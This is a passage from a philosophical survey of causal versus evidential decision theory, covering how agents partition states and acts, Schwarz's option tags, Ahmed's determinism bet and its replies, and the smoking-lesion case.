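Garrabrant thinks both ways of adding detail are bad, and that the right way depends on how the agent's decision comes about. His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma against someone who thinks similarly. Part of the agent's reasoning is shared with the other player and part is her own. In a simple version using the switches, the first is up if the shared reasoning favors cooperating, and the second is up if her own part does. She cooperates if at least one is up, and the other player cooperates if the first is up. If we suppose she cooperates because of the shared reasoning, the other player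 certainly cooperates, but if we suppose she cooperates because of her own part, the other player cooperates with probability ½. Garrabrant expects the right answer to lie somewhere between the evidential and causal extremes, but doesn't give a rule for finding it.

### How far does this account go?

The agent in Garrabrant's theory makes no observations, so her acts are more like policies she adopts before learning anything, whereas the patient has just seen her test results. Garrabrant calls the post speculative, leaves out some proofs, and expects to regret some of the definitions. He says he defines the evidential and causal counterfactuals loosely because he only wants to show that the framework can represent them.

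One commenter doubts that ordinary events could be counterfactable. The causal history of almost any event on Earth includes nearly everything that happened here before it, so a counterfactable event might have to specify almost the whole state of the world at some time. The commenter's example is imagining a snowstorm in Vermont last night while holding fixed the previous day's weather, which didn't lead to one. This supposition makes less sense the more closely we examine it.

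Replies to the comment suggest ways of making histories smaller. We could take some facts as given, such as everything that happened before two prisoners went to separate cells. We could also reason with a high-level model of the world, or treat counterfactability as a matter of degree. These suggestions are plausible, and people with coarse concepts already do something like the second. But a model can make a history look small by leaving out a common cause, as the smoker's does if she has never heard of the lesion. Her act is counterfactable in her model but not in a more complete one.

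An agent also needs the right factorization, and she may not be able to infer it from her probabilities. Suppose a hidden relay makes the second switch either copy the first or take the opposite position, with equal probability. Each of the four combinations still has probability ¼, but the factors are now the first switch and the relay. "The second switch is up" is no longer counterfactable, because a change in either the first switch or the relay could bring it about. An agent who considers only the switches' positions can't tell this arrangement from the original.

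### What can an agent be sure she is choosing?

Making acts more specific can also make the agent's decision worse. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) asks which propositions should represent an agent's options and finds that they can easily be too specific or too coarse.

Suppose you find a shrub with berries that are in fact blueberries, but you think they may be poisonous tutsan berries. If you eat one, you eat a blueberry. But "I eat a blueberry" can't be one of your options, because it rules out the possibility of poisoning. If eating a blueberry has a value of 5, eating a tutsan berry has a value of −100, and your credence that these are tutsan berries is 0.9, then eating a berry from the shrub has a value of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89.5. This takes account of your doubts, which the value of 5 for eating a blueberry does not. Changing from EDT to CDT doesn't help, since supposing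 that you eat a blueberry excludes poisoning on either theory.

Other descriptions leave out too much. Suppose someone rewards you for closing your eyes unintentionally and punishes you for closing them intentionally. You sensibly decide to keep them open. If you did close them, it would most likely be by accident, so "I close my eyes" has a high expected utility. But you can't decide to close them by accident. Like the patient's 0.61, this expected utility depends on ways of making the description true that you can't choose.

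Schwarz sets out several conditions on options, which are in tension with each other. An option must be something the agent can make true, and she must be able to become rationally certain of it just by making a decision. If you know that one of two berries is a blueberry but can't tell which, the second condition rules out eating a blueberry as an option. You can be sure that some available decision would lead you to eat the blueberry, but choosing a berry won't make you sure that you have picked the right one. Finally, the options must cover everything the agent can do, with a separate option for each available act.

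Jeffrey's example of an experienced marksman shows why all of these conditions are hard to satisfy together. As the wind changes, the marksman adjusts his posture and the direction of his rifle. He has voluntary control over thousands of slightly different positions that "I shoot at the target" doesn't distinguish, but he has no idea which angles and forces in his joints he is choosing. If a precise description of those forces were one of his options, and someone offered a prize for adopting that exact position, he would be irrational not to win it. Schwarz rejects the reply that the marksman chooses only to aim and his body does the rest, because where he points the rifle depends on his goals and information.

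### Decisions, gambles and tags

One response is to treat options as decisions instead of bodily movements. Sobel, Weirich, Joyce and Brian Hedden have proposed versions of this. You can't be completely sure that you will raise your arm, since your muscles may have stopped working, but perhaps you can be sure that you will decide to raise it. If raising your arm were itself an option, it would be rated highly merely because it rules out paralysis, and your wish not to be paralyzed is no reason to raise your arm. The proposal also explains why it can make sense to decide something just to stop worrying about it.

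Schwarz thinks this idea is on the right track but doesn't yet solve the problem. The marksman's decision, in ordinary words, is to shoot at the target, which is still too coarse. If we instead describe the decision by its exact physical effects, he doesn't know that this is what he is deciding. People can also be unsure what they have decided, or whether they have the willpower to decide it.

Jeffrey suggested that an option might be represented by probabilities for several results instead of by a single proposition. For example, a robot might have the option of moving left with probability 0.8 and staying where it is with probability 0.2. This avoids assuming that the robot will succeed. But if the robot learns that the floor is slippery, the probabilities may both change to 0.5, and Jeffrey's model doesn't explain how the robot works out which options it now has. A programmer could build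 in a formula for slippery floors and glass walls, but the robot should be able to discover new obstacles for itself.

Schwarz combines the two ideas. When an agent chooses, her beliefs and desires produce an internal state that controls what she does, like a command to a robot's motors. Schwarz proposes that each such state X has its own tag, X*, to which the agent can assign a probability. The tag is a new, primitive item that doesn't describe the state or the resulting movement, and it is logically compatible with any ordinary proposition about the world. When the agent chooses X*, she becomes certain of X* and X occurs.

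The robot can then assign a probability of 0.8 to moving left, conditional on its tag for the command to move left. By observing what happens after it chooses the tag, the robot learns when the command works. Becoming certain of the tag doesn't commit the robot to any claim about the floor. The marksman can likewise have thousands of tags without knowing any description that distinguishes them.

On this proposal, the agent's own partition of her acts is finer than she can put into words. It is still her own, because she assigns probabilities to its cells and they guide what she does. She also needs a way to apply what she learns about one tag to similar ones, since the marksman can't have tried every position in every wind. Schwarz concedes that unstructured tags would be inefficient to compute with and leaves the details open.

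Schwarz thinks ordinary descriptions of acts are usually good enough for everyday purposes. "Eat a berry from the shrub" leaves out how you hold the berry, but this rarely affects the value of eating it. The description also rules out the possibility that you are paralyzed, but considering that possibility probably wouldn't change what you should do. When failure matters more, you can switch to "decide to eat a berry". The patient can't rely on "lower my cholesterol", because the details it leaves out make the difference between 0.1 and 0.8.

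Some cases remain difficult. Suppose a demon will strike you down if he detects that you are about to decide to turn left. You have a tag for turning left, but you can't choose it. Schwarz is inclined to restrict decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions, and admits that this sets aside possible counterexamples. Setting aside agents who merely suspect that such a demon exists would be more worrying. They seem to have a reason not to decide to turn left, but the theory can't easily represent this reason, because the demon would strike before they made the decision.

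Tags also don't settle the dispute between EDT and CDT. If the lesion makes a certain control state more likely, choosing the corresponding tag is evidence of the lesion, even though the tag itself isn't about the lesion. Schwarz's model may help to explain why people think of their choices as interventions that nothing else determines, but he leaves open whether it justifies this view. By Garrabrant's standard, the smoker's tag isn't specific enough, because she could still find out whether she has the lesion by learning why she chose the tag.

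## Does determinism give a reason to use coarser states?

Determinism raises a further difficulty, however precisely an agent describes her acts. Laws of nature are deterministic if, together with the complete state of the world at one time, they fix its state at every other time. Suppose such laws hold and a woman leaves her umbrella at home. Then there is no possible world with the same past and laws as hers in which she takes it. To ask what would have happened if she had taken it, we have to imagine a different past or a violation of the laws.

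Philosophers disagree about whether to change the past or the laws. Lewis keeps the past as it was until shortly before the act, then allows a small "miracle", an event that breaks the actual laws, such as the firing of one neuron. Cian Dorr keeps the laws and lets the past differ all the way back, but only in microscopic details. A woman whose states are "rain" and "no rain" can ignore this disagreement. On either account, if it is raining, it is also raining in the nearest world where she takes the umbrella. Her cells therefore meet the agreement condition from the lamp example.

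Determinism seems to give a good argument for coarser states. If it is true, a state that includes the whole past and all the laws is compatible with only one act. Hedden, whom McNamara quotes in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, uses this point against Lewis and Skyrms. The past and the laws don't depend causally on what the agent does, so a maximally specific dependency hypothesis may include them, and then some of the agent's acts have no expected utility.

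### Ahmed's bet

Arif Ahmed devised a bet whose payoff depends on the past, so the agent's states cannot leave the past out. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie must choose between two bets on a proposition P. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is, roughly, the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

| | P | Not P |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
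| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

More exactly, P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that Suzie lowers her hand. P refers to the actual laws even when we evaluate it at other worlds, so its truth at a world depends only on what that world was like on that day. Suzie is certain of determinism but doesn't know which act the past determines.

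Bet 1 is better by $9 in each column, and nothing she does now affects the distant past. If p is her credence in P, and we hold the past fixed as Lewis does, the counterfactual formula gives:

CEU(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

CEU(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Yet Suzie loses $1 if she takes Bet 1, because P is then false, and wins $1 if she takes Bet 2, because P is then true. So Jeffrey's formula gives −1 for Bet 1 and 1 for Bet 2. Ahmed adds that a bookmaker could win a dollar from a hand-raiser every time they played. He tried the example in seminars and pubs, and everyone preferred Bet 2. The causal theorists among them denied that CDT recommends Bet 1.

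Ahmed also redraws the table with the states "the laws hold" and "the laws are broken". Bet 1 then pays −$1 if the laws hold and $10 if they are broken, while Bet 2 pays $1 and −$10, so taking Bet 1 looks like betting against the laws of nature. As with the right-or-wrong partition in Newcomb's problem, this change reverses the recommendation of Savage's formula but not that of the counterfactual formula. In the worlds where Suzie takes Bet 2, which have probability p, taking Bet 1 would have required a miracle and won her $10. In the other worlds, Bet 1 loses $1, so the counterfactual formula again gives Bet 1 a value of 11p − 1.

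Suzie can't simply leave P out of her states, because they have to settle what she wins, and that depends on P. The alternative is a single cell that contains every world. This favors Bet 2, but it turns CDT into EDT, which recommends abstaining in the smoking lesion case. A causal theorist who uses a single cell here needs a reason that doesn't also apply in the smoking lesion case. Ahmed thinks a causal theorist can't use this one-column table, because CDT takes account of what would happen if the agent acted otherwise, even in worlds that are certainly not actual.

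Dorr's account of nearness solves this version of the problem. If the laws stay the same and the past varies, P would be false if Suzie took Bet 1 and true if she took Bet 2, so Bet 2 scores higher. But in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment replaces P with a proposition that refers to the actual past instead of the actual laws, namely that the laws, combined with the actual world's state at noon yesterday, determine the second act. On Dorr's account, the laws would be the same whichever act she chose, so this proposition's truth value would be too, and the first act is again better by $9.

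Giving up determinism may not help either. Ahmed imagines laws that give some proposition Q about the past a probability of 20 per cent given the first of two acts and 80 per cent given the second. The first act pays $3 if Q is true and −$1 otherwise, while the second pays $1 if Q is true and −$3 otherwise. The first act pays $2 more whether or not Q is true, but its conditional expected payoff is −$0.20, against $0.20 for the second. This version is a weaker challenge to CDT because it closely resembles Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, where two-boxers already accept the lower conditional expectation.

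### Does Suzie have a decision to make?

Joyce has argued that a case like Suzie's isn't a real decision. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, explain that his argument depends on how the agent divides up the states. The woman with the umbrella faces a choice relative to "rain" and "no rain", since each state leaves both acts open. If her states were "rain, and the laws determine that I take the umbrella" and so on, she would only be finding out what she was going to do. She doesn't need such states, but Suzie does, because Suzie's payoffs depend on P. On this view, CDT gives Suzie no advice, bad or otherwise, because she isn't facing a real decision.

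Sandgren and Williamson ask why caring about P should turn a decision into a discovery. The woman with the umbrella may be just as certain as Suzie that the past determines what she will do. Neither knows which act that is, so both can treat their options as open. They also describe a case with three acts:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A₂ | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A₃ | 10 | 10 | 0 |

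Here the new states P, Q and R determine that the agent doesn't do A₁, A₂ and A₃ respectively. Each state leaves two acts open, so by Joyce's own test she has a choice. If her credence is 0.8 in P and 0.1 in each of the other states, CDT assigns a value of 80 to A₁ and 9 to each of the other acts. But A₁ can never yield 100, because it yields that much only in P, which rules it out.

Sandgren and Williamson propose keeping fine states and removing some of the outcomes. If P is true, "if I took Bet 1, I would win $10" is also true, but they consider it irrelevant to Suzie's choice because she knows she could win the $10 only if a law were violated. For each act, the agent drops the states in which that act would certainly violate the laws. She rescales her credences in the remaining states to add up to 1 and applies Lewis's formula. Only the state "not P" remains for Bet 1, which scores −1,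 and only P remains for Bet 2, which scores 1. In the case with three acts, A₁ scores 0 and the others score 10. In Newcomb's problem, the agent drops no states, so she still takes both boxes.

The difficulty is how sure Suzie has to be that an outcome would violate the laws. Sandgren and Williamson consider requiring certainty, high confidence or knowledge, and don't choose between them. If the rule requires certainty, a tiny loss of confidence changes the advice abruptly. Bet 2 is ahead by $2 when Suzie is certain, but Bet 1 is ahead by $9 as soon as she isn't. They reply that losing certainty can make an impossible outcome possible, which might justify a sudden change. That justification is hard to accept if the chance of winning the $10 is one in a million. Requiring only high confidence would still produce a sudden change, but at a lower level of confidence.

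Kment proposes a theory whose recommendations can change gradually. The agent considers whether all the facts that her decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws, determine what she does. She evaluates an act by EDT on the assumption that they do, and by CDT on the assumption that they don't. The act's value is a weighted average of the two results, with weights that depend on her beliefs about which assumption is true.

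If the past and the laws don't determine what Suzie does, P is false, so Bet 1 is worth −1 and Bet 2 is worth −10. If they do, Bet 1 has an evidential value of −1 and Bet 2 has an evidential value of 1. Let v be the weight on the evidential value of Bet 2. Bet 1 scores −1 whatever the weights, and Bet 2 scores v − 10(1 − v) = 11v − 10, which is greater than −1 when v is above 9/11, or about 0.82. So a slight doubt about determinism doesn't change what she should do.

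A drawback of Kment's theory is that it gives EDT a much larger role. As he states the theory, someone certain that the unaffected facts determine her act should evaluate that act evidentially, and a convinced determinist believes this about every act. She would apparently have to take one box in Newcomb's problem too. Kment accepts that his theory disagrees with CDT about some Newcomb cases, and he rejects the dominance principle behind CDT's verdict. But few two-boxers would expect their choice of boxes to depend on whether they believe in determinism.

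### Letting the context choose the states

McNamara does use determinism as a reason for coarser states. He starts by observing that what we hold fixed in a counterfactual depends on the context. Suppose you decline a bet on a coin that is already in the air, and it lands heads. "If you had accepted, you would have won" seems true, because we hold fixed how the coin landed. On his account, the context raises the question "How did the coin land?", and a question is a partition whose cells are the possible answers. The nearest world where you accept must lie in the same cell as the actual world.

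A partition can play this role in a decision only if the agent's acts don't influence which cell is true and every cell is compatible with every act. The cells need to specify only the background factors relevant in the context, so they can be much coarser than Lewis's dependency hypotheses. In Newcomb's problem the cells specify how much money is in the opaque box, so the theory recommends taking both boxes, as the counterfactual formula did.

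McNamara's version of Suzie's bet replaces P with H, a specific description of the past. L states the laws, and the agent is nearly certain that L is true. H and L together determine that she takes Bet 2, while not-H and L determine that she takes Bet 1. He thinks that two questions are then in play. One divides the worlds into H and not-H, and favors Bet 1. The other has these three cells:

| | L | H, but not L | Neither H nor L |
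|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −$1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | $1 | −$10 |

The agent has nearly all her credence in the first column, so she should take Bet 2. She can't combine the two partitions by taking every intersection of their cells, because "H and L" would exclude Bet 1 and "L but not H" would exclude Bet 2. McNamara therefore uses the finest partition that is coarser than both, which here has a single cell containing every world.

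A single cell doesn't restrict which worlds can count as nearest. McNamara spreads the agent's credence over all orderings of worlds by nearness, according to her credences in the worlds. Under his rule, her credence that she would win $10 if she took Bet 1 equals her conditional credence that she wins $10 given that she takes it, which is close to zero. Bet 1 then has a value of about −1 and Bet 2 a value of about 1, so the theory agrees with EDT here, although it still uses counterfactuals.

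The answer now depends on which questions the context raises. If the context in Newcomb's problem could raise "Is the predictor right?", the agent might be able to use that question to justify taking one box. McNamara excludes it partly because it would require a backtracking reading, on which the past would have been different if the agent had chosen differently. But holding L fixed in the deterministic bet has the same consequence, since an agent who takes Bet 2 when L is true could have taken Bet 1 without violating L only if the past had been different. McNamara's better reason is that the agent's choice affects whether the prediction is right but not whether L is true.

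The move to a coarser partition also needs more support. McNamara has some sympathy for the view that CDT has no single answer when two questions lead to conflicting answers. He rejects it mainly because Bet 2 is so clearly right. That doesn't explain why an agent with two useful partitions should respond by ignoring both distinctions.

### Keeping both the past and the laws

In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow tries to keep two claims that other theories treat as alternatives: if you had chosen differently, no law would have been violated, and if you had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. Both seem true if we hold fixed whatever your choice doesn't influence.

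The two can't both be true on standard theories, because those theories include a closure principle. If A □→ Q and A □→ R are true, and Q and R together necessitate S, then A □→ S is true. Under determinism, the initial conditions and the absence of violations together necessitate your actual choice. Accepting both claims would therefore imply that if you had chosen differently, you would have chosen as you did. Gallow rejects the closure principle to avoid this absurdity.

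Gallow instead uses causal models, in which changing the agent's choice changes only what the choice influences. In one of his examples, you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that no miracle ever occurs. Bet a pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is. Bet b pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is. On Lewis's account, whichever bet you take, taking the other would have required a miracle. If you take a, you get $10 but would have got $11 from b, and if you take b, you get $1 but would have got nothing from a. CDT therefore prefers b by $1. Gallow's model holds the absence of a miracle fixed, so a pays $10 and b pays $1. He treats a similar bet on the initial conditions the same way.

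This proposal also relies on a restriction on the states. All the variables in a model must be "independently fixable", meaning that every combination of their values must be possible. A model can include your choice and whether there is a miracle, or your choice and the initial conditions. It can't include all three if one possible value of the initial conditions is a complete description that determines your choice unless there is a miracle.

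Rejecting closure has a serious drawback, because someone who reasons about what would happen if she acted differently can no longer combine two conclusions and rely on what follows from them. The proposal may also give Suzie the same result as before. If the model treats P as something her choice doesn't influence, P stays fixed when she changes bets, and Bet 1 is again better by $9.

### Elga's proof

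Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* argues that no other way of supposing an act gives causal theorists everything they want. His target is any theory that, like EDT and the standard versions of CDT, averages the values of worlds using a probability function P_A that gives the act A probability 1.

Elga considers two kinds of problem. In one, the agent cares only about telling the truth and is confident that a deterministic theory L is true, so she should affirm L. In the other, as in Newcomb's problem and Suzie's bet, one act is better whatever is true about the past, so a causal theorist should choose that act. To see how these verdicts conflict, suppose the agent affirms L by raising her hand and denies it by lowering her hand. As in McNamara's example, H and L together determine that she lowers her hand, and not-H and L together determine that she raises it. We can then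 argue as follows.

1. Suppose she bets on H by raising or lowering her hand. A theory that always favors the act that is better in both columns, however small the margin, must give H the same probability whichever act she supposes. Let this probability be h.
2. In no possible world are H and L both true while she raises her hand. So P_raise(L) is at most 1 − h.
3. In no possible world is L true and H false while she lowers her hand. So P_lower(L) is at most h.
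4. Adding these, P_raise(L) + P_lower(L) is at most 1.
5. If a true answer is worth 1 and a false one 0, affirming L is worth P_raise(L) and denying it is worth 1 − P_lower(L). Affirming is better only if P_raise(L) + P_lower(L) is more than 1, which step 4 rules out.

So even an agent who is 99 per cent confident of L can't do better by affirming it than by denying it. On Lewis's account of nearness, she does slightly worse. Suppose that wherever L is actually false, it would still be false whichever hand movement she made. Then denying L scores higher by exactly her credence that L is false, which is 0.01.

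The proof uses no counterfactuals, so a better account of nearness won't refute it. A causal theorist has to give up one of the two verdicts or stop evaluating acts in this way. McNamara, Kment, and Sandgren and Williamson all give up the causal verdict about the past. The proof doesn't cover Gallow's semantics, because a single probability function over possible worlds can't make H, L and the raised hand all certain. McNamara quotes Elga's view that people sympathetic to CDT are under some pressure to endorse the losing bet, since the argument for it is as good as the argument for taking both boxes. McNamara answers that two-boxing is better on every admissible reading of the counterfactuals, but Bet 1 is better only on some.

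Fusco defends CDT in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. She treats the laws as a kind of predictor and points out that CDT's evaluations depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to perform each act. This likelihood can differ between Elga's two problems, so Fusco questions whether the agent must use the same suppositional probabilities in both. But steps 2 to 5 hold whatever the agent expects to do, provided that supposing an act doesn't change the probability of H. Affirming is better only if supposing an act changes that probability when the bet is on L, although it mustn't when the bet is on H.

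Coarse partitions allow this. If the agent's cells are "L" and "not L", supposing either act leaves her credence in L at 0.99, and she affirms L. If they are "H" and "not H", supposing either act leaves her credence in H unchanged, and she takes the bet that is better whether or not H is true. She gets the causal theorist's verdict in each problem by using the partition that fits the payoffs. But she then supposes the same hand movement in two incompatible ways, and she cannot combine them for a bet that depends on both H and L.

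### Are counterfactual and causal decision theory different?

In *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023), Hedden draws a different lesson from determinism. He thinks an agent should evaluate an act by what would probably happen if she performed it. He considers this theory a rival to CDT, which he takes to be about what acts cause. Determinism is one of the cases he uses to distinguish the two theories. If Suzie had acted differently, the past or the laws would have been different, although she can't cause either to be different.

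McNamara adapts one of Hedden's cases, in which the bets are on D. With Suzie's payoffs, D is the proposition that the past and the laws, whatever they are, determine that she takes Bet 2. Hedden argues that D is about things beyond her causal control, so CDT recommends Bet 1, which is better by $9 whether or not D is true. But if the nearest world where she takes Bet 1 is also deterministic, its past and laws determine that she takes Bet 1, so D is false there. The counterfactual formula therefore gives −1 for Bet 1 and 1 for Bet 2, and recommends Bet 2.

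In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow replies that the founders of CDT, including Stalnaker, Gibbard, Harper and Lewis, already defended the theory that Hedden presents as an alternative. If so, the right verdict about D counts in favor of CDT. McNamara likewise doubts that any formulation of CDT recommends Bet 1 in this case, though he concedes that some may give no advice.

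An example from *Causal Decision Theory is false* supports Gallow's use of the name. An assassin knows that an equally skilled backup will shoot if and only if he doesn't. His shot would cause the victim's death, but the victim would die anyway. Ahmed thinks a decision theory should ignore this kind of causation, because the victim dies in both courses of events the assassin is comparing. So even a critic of CDT thinks that what matters to the decision is what would happen, not what the act would cause.

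The counterfactual theory deals with D only because D's truth value would change if Suzie acted differently. P refers to the actual laws and to a particular day in the distant past, so on Lewis's account its truth value would not change, and the theory still recommends the bet that she is certain to lose.

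## Should an agent's counterfactuals follow its own partition?

An agent who picks a different partition for each bet may have to suppose the same act in incompatible ways, so we need to know which partition should govern her counterfactuals. One view is that her own partition always should, however coarse it is. Another is that the correct causal structure should, regardless of which distinctions she draws. A more moderate view is that she may use her own partition when she has reason to think it adequate, meaning that it ranks her acts the same way the finest relevant description would. Most of the relevant arguments come from work on other questions.

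### Advice that the agent can use

Suppose we tell the agent in front of the lamp to press the button if the circuit is intact. If she has never thought about circuits, this advice doesn't help her. She can use only her own credences and utilities, so it seems natural to evaluate her acts over the cells of her own partition.

Causal decision theorists accept part of this argument. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) quotes Joyce's view that causal probabilities should reflect the decision maker's own judgments about what she can influence. CDT therefore doesn't require her to know the true causal structure.

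But the argument shows only that the weights should come from the agent. She can understand "if I pressed, the lamp would light", have a credence of 0.7 in it and turn out to be wrong, without knowing what would make it true. Reading the counterfactual cell by cell wouldn't make it easier to use either, because she knows from experience how often buttons work but not which cell is nearest.

Hoek's *Questions in Action* (2022) gives a more detailed account of how partitions guide choices. Like McNamara, Hoek treats a question as a partition. Someone choosing a wine without knowing whether dinner will be chicken, beef or herring faces the question of what is for dinner. On his theory, every belief answers some question and guides a choice only if the choice raises that question.

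In one of his examples, a sphinx promises to make Tom rich if he can name an English word that ends in "-mt". Tom can't think of one, but that night he writes "dreamt" in a letter. He can answer the question he faces when writing the letter, which is how to spell "dreamt", but he has no view on the sphinx's question of which words end in "-mt". So Tom doesn't use the same partition for every decision.

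In Hoek's definitions, counterfactuals determine which partitions fit a choice, rather than the agent's partition determining her counterfactuals. A choice raises a question if each option has the same value throughout each cell of that question's partition. An option's value at a world depends on what would have happened there if the agent had taken it. Hoek assumes a causal approach and Stalnaker's semantics, so each option has exactly one outcome at each world.

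In the lamp example, with the earlier payoffs, pressing would be worth 4 in some of the "not pressed, dark" worlds and −6 in others, so the agent's partition doesn't fit her choice. By Hoek's definition, she faces the question of whether the circuit is intact, even if she has no concept of a circuit. Hoek also wants to explain and predict what people do. His theory explains why Tom misses out on the money, but it doesn't imply that Tom's partition was good enough for the choice he faced.

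Having fine enough cells may not be sufficient either. In *Idle Questions*, Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal object that Hoek credits people with too many beliefs. On his account, anyone who can answer a fine question can also answer every coarser one. Their example is Chip, who knows that the security code on his debit card is 107. Each possible code is either prime or not, so "Is the code prime?" is coarser than "What is the code?", and Hoek's account implies that Chip believes his code is prime. But he may never have worked that out. Suppose someone offers him a choice between $10 if the code is prime and $1 for certain. Each possible code determines what each option pays, yet Chip may not know which to take. Besides having the right cells, he needs to know what his acts would yield in each one.

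### Does causation depend on the agent's perspective?

If causation depends on the perspective of agents, there may be no independent causal structure for counterfactuals to follow. Price defends a modest version of this idea by comparing causation with chance. Lewis held that guiding our credences is part of what makes something a chance, and Price proposes that guiding the conditional credences used in EDT is likewise part of what makes something a causal relation. He describes CDT and EDT as objective and subjective faces of "the same practical coin".

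In *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu (2018) develop this idea into a dilemma for causal decision theorists. They begin with an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett, in which he finds that whenever he says “Click!” before opening an envelope, it doesn't contain a bill. After months of this, he has found no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational to go on saying “Click!”. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for each “Click!”. The envelope already contains a bill or it doesn't, so keeping quiet saves tuppence either way, just as taking both boxes gains $1,000 either way in Newcomb's problem.

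To apply CDT, we have to decide whether saying "Click!" causes the absence of a bill. Suppose we use a criterion for causation that doesn't mention rational action, such as the rule that causes never come after their effects. We then have to explain why a rational agent should always respect this criterion, even when ignoring it seems to keep the bills away. Price and Liu think any other criterion of this kind would face the same challenge, because for each one we can imagine a useful correlation that doesn't meet it.

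Suppose instead that we count saying "Click!" as a cause only if it is a rational way to avoid bills. Then we can't use CDT to decide whether to pay the tuppence, because we would have to know whether paying is rational before we could apply the theory. Price and Liu expect us to fall back on the evidential theorist's account of rationality, on which paying is rational.

A causal theorist can reply that if Dummett had kept quiet, the envelope would still have contained no bill and he would have been tuppence richer. Dummett doubted that our usual methods of judging counterfactuals work in such a strange case. He may be right, but the smoking lesion isn't strange in this way. If people smoked or abstained on the toss of a coin, cancer would be equally common in both groups, and both sides could accept this as evidence that smoking doesn't cause cancer. Price himself agrees with causal theorists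 about realistic cases and with one-boxers about the most "supernatural" versions of Newcomb's problem. He bases this position partly on cases where someone foresees the result of a chance event. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adam Bales and Gallow think CDT can handle such cases on its own.

Even if Price is right, it doesn't seem to follow that each agent's partition determines what causes what. People can be wrong about the chance that a coin lands heads, although guiding credence is part of what makes it a chance. They could be wrong about causes in the same way. A smoker who has never heard of the lesion would still be mistaken in thinking that smoking causes cancer.

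### Two smokers with the same evidence

Omar and Nora both know that half of all people smoke, and that 74 per cent of smokers and 26 per cent of non-smokers get cancer. They have no other relevant evidence. For both of them, smoking adds 10 units of utility and cancer subtracts 100. Omar is sure that smoking causes the extra cancers, because no other explanation has occurred to him. Nora has thought of another explanation, a lesion that makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. She gives it a credence of 0.9 and Omar's explanation 0.1.

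The lesion figures from earlier supply the values in the bottom row. The credences are made up for this example.

| Explanation | Omar's credence | Nora's credence | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking causes cancer | 1 | 0.1 | −64 | −26 |
| A lesion leads to both | None | 0.9 | −40 | −50 |

Under CDT, Omar should abstain. For Nora, smoking is worth −42.4 and abstaining −47.6, so she should smoke. She should instead abstain if her credence in the lesion explanation falls below about 0.79.

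When Omar and Nora discuss whether Omar would get cancer if he smoked, they seem to be discussing the same thing. If each were talking about the cells of their own partition, they could give opposite answers and both be right. This is a good reason to let the causal structure, rather than the speaker's partition, determine whether the counterfactual is true.

If the lesion explanation is correct, Omar would do better to smoke, and a doctor who knew this could tell him so. But it doesn't follow that he should smoke, because smoking would be reckless given what he believes now. Whether his choice is rational depends on his own view of the causal structure, even though the correct structure determines which act would turn out better.

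To see whether Omar and Nora differ in rationality, information or concepts, we can ask what would make them agree. More data of the same kind wouldn't make them agree, because both explanations fit the same cancer rates in another million people. So they don't differ because Nora has more information. Omar needs the concept of a common cause such as the lesion, but acquiring it may not be enough. He might understand Nora's explanation, give it a credence of only 0.1, and still abstain. They would then disagree about how plausible the explanation is, and a randomized trial could resolve that disagreement.

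A causal theorist would call someone irrational only if they shared Nora's credences but based the choice on the 74 and 26 per cent alone. An evidential theorist would recommend basing the choice on those figures alone. On either explanation, the probability of cancer is 0.74 given smoking and 0.26 given abstaining, so EDT tells both Omar and Nora to abstain. Lacking the concept of the lesion changes only the causal theory's recommendation.

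Whether we can criticize Omar depends on which concept he lacks. If he has only never heard of the lesion, he could still wonder whether something leads people both to smoke and to get cancer, and that hypothesis is a legitimate, though coarse, cell for his partition. If he often thinks about common causes in other settings but forgot to do so here, he has been careless. If he lacks the concept of a common cause altogether, it is harder to see what he did wrong.

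### Can an agent test her own partition?

Allowing an agent to use her own partition when she has reason to think it adequate avoids condemning Omar automatically, but it requires some way of checking. Gallow reports a condition from Lewis that could serve as part of a test. A partition of states is "rich" if adding the true dependency hypothesis never changes the value of an act combined with a state. In symbols, for every act A, state S and dependency hypothesis K:

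V(A & S & K) = V(A & S)

Here V is the value that Jeffrey's rule gives. In the lesion example, rain and no rain in Paris fail this test. Smoking when it rains is worth −64, but −80 if the smoker also has the lesion. "Cancer" and "no cancer" pass, because smoking and getting cancer is worth −90 with or without the lesion. If a partition passes, the values in her table are right, but she still has to get the weights right by judging how likely she would be to get cancer if she smoked.

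A cell that mixes different cases is easy to overlook. In another of Hoek's examples, Juliet finds a note with the last four digits of a caller's number, recognizes them as Romeo's, and rushes off to see him. Hoek thinks her choice raises the question of whose number ends in those digits. Kipper and colleagues point out that someone else with the same last four digits might have called. They suggest payoffs on which staying at home is worth −20 if Romeo called and 0 if he didn't. Knowing that Romeo's number ends in those digits doesn't settle which payoff Juliet would get, so Hoek's question doesn't meet his own condition.

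An agent can also divide her cells in every way she can think of and see whether the ranking of her acts changes, but this test gives only weak evidence. In the smoking example, dividing by the blood marker leaves the ranking unchanged, while dividing by the lesion reverses it. A change in the ranking doesn't prove a mistake either. The employee who divided her cells by whether there was a note in her bag replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one. An agent needs some causal knowledge to know which refinements to trust.

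A more useful method is to calculate how much the missing distinctions could matter. The lamp agent's credences put the probability that the lamp would light between 0.35 and 0.85. If light is worth 10 and pressing subtracts only 3, pressing is worth between 0.5 and 5.5, so she should press no matter how the hidden facts divide the mixed cell. If pressing subtracts 6, as before, it could be better or worse than doing nothing, and she needs to know more before deciding.

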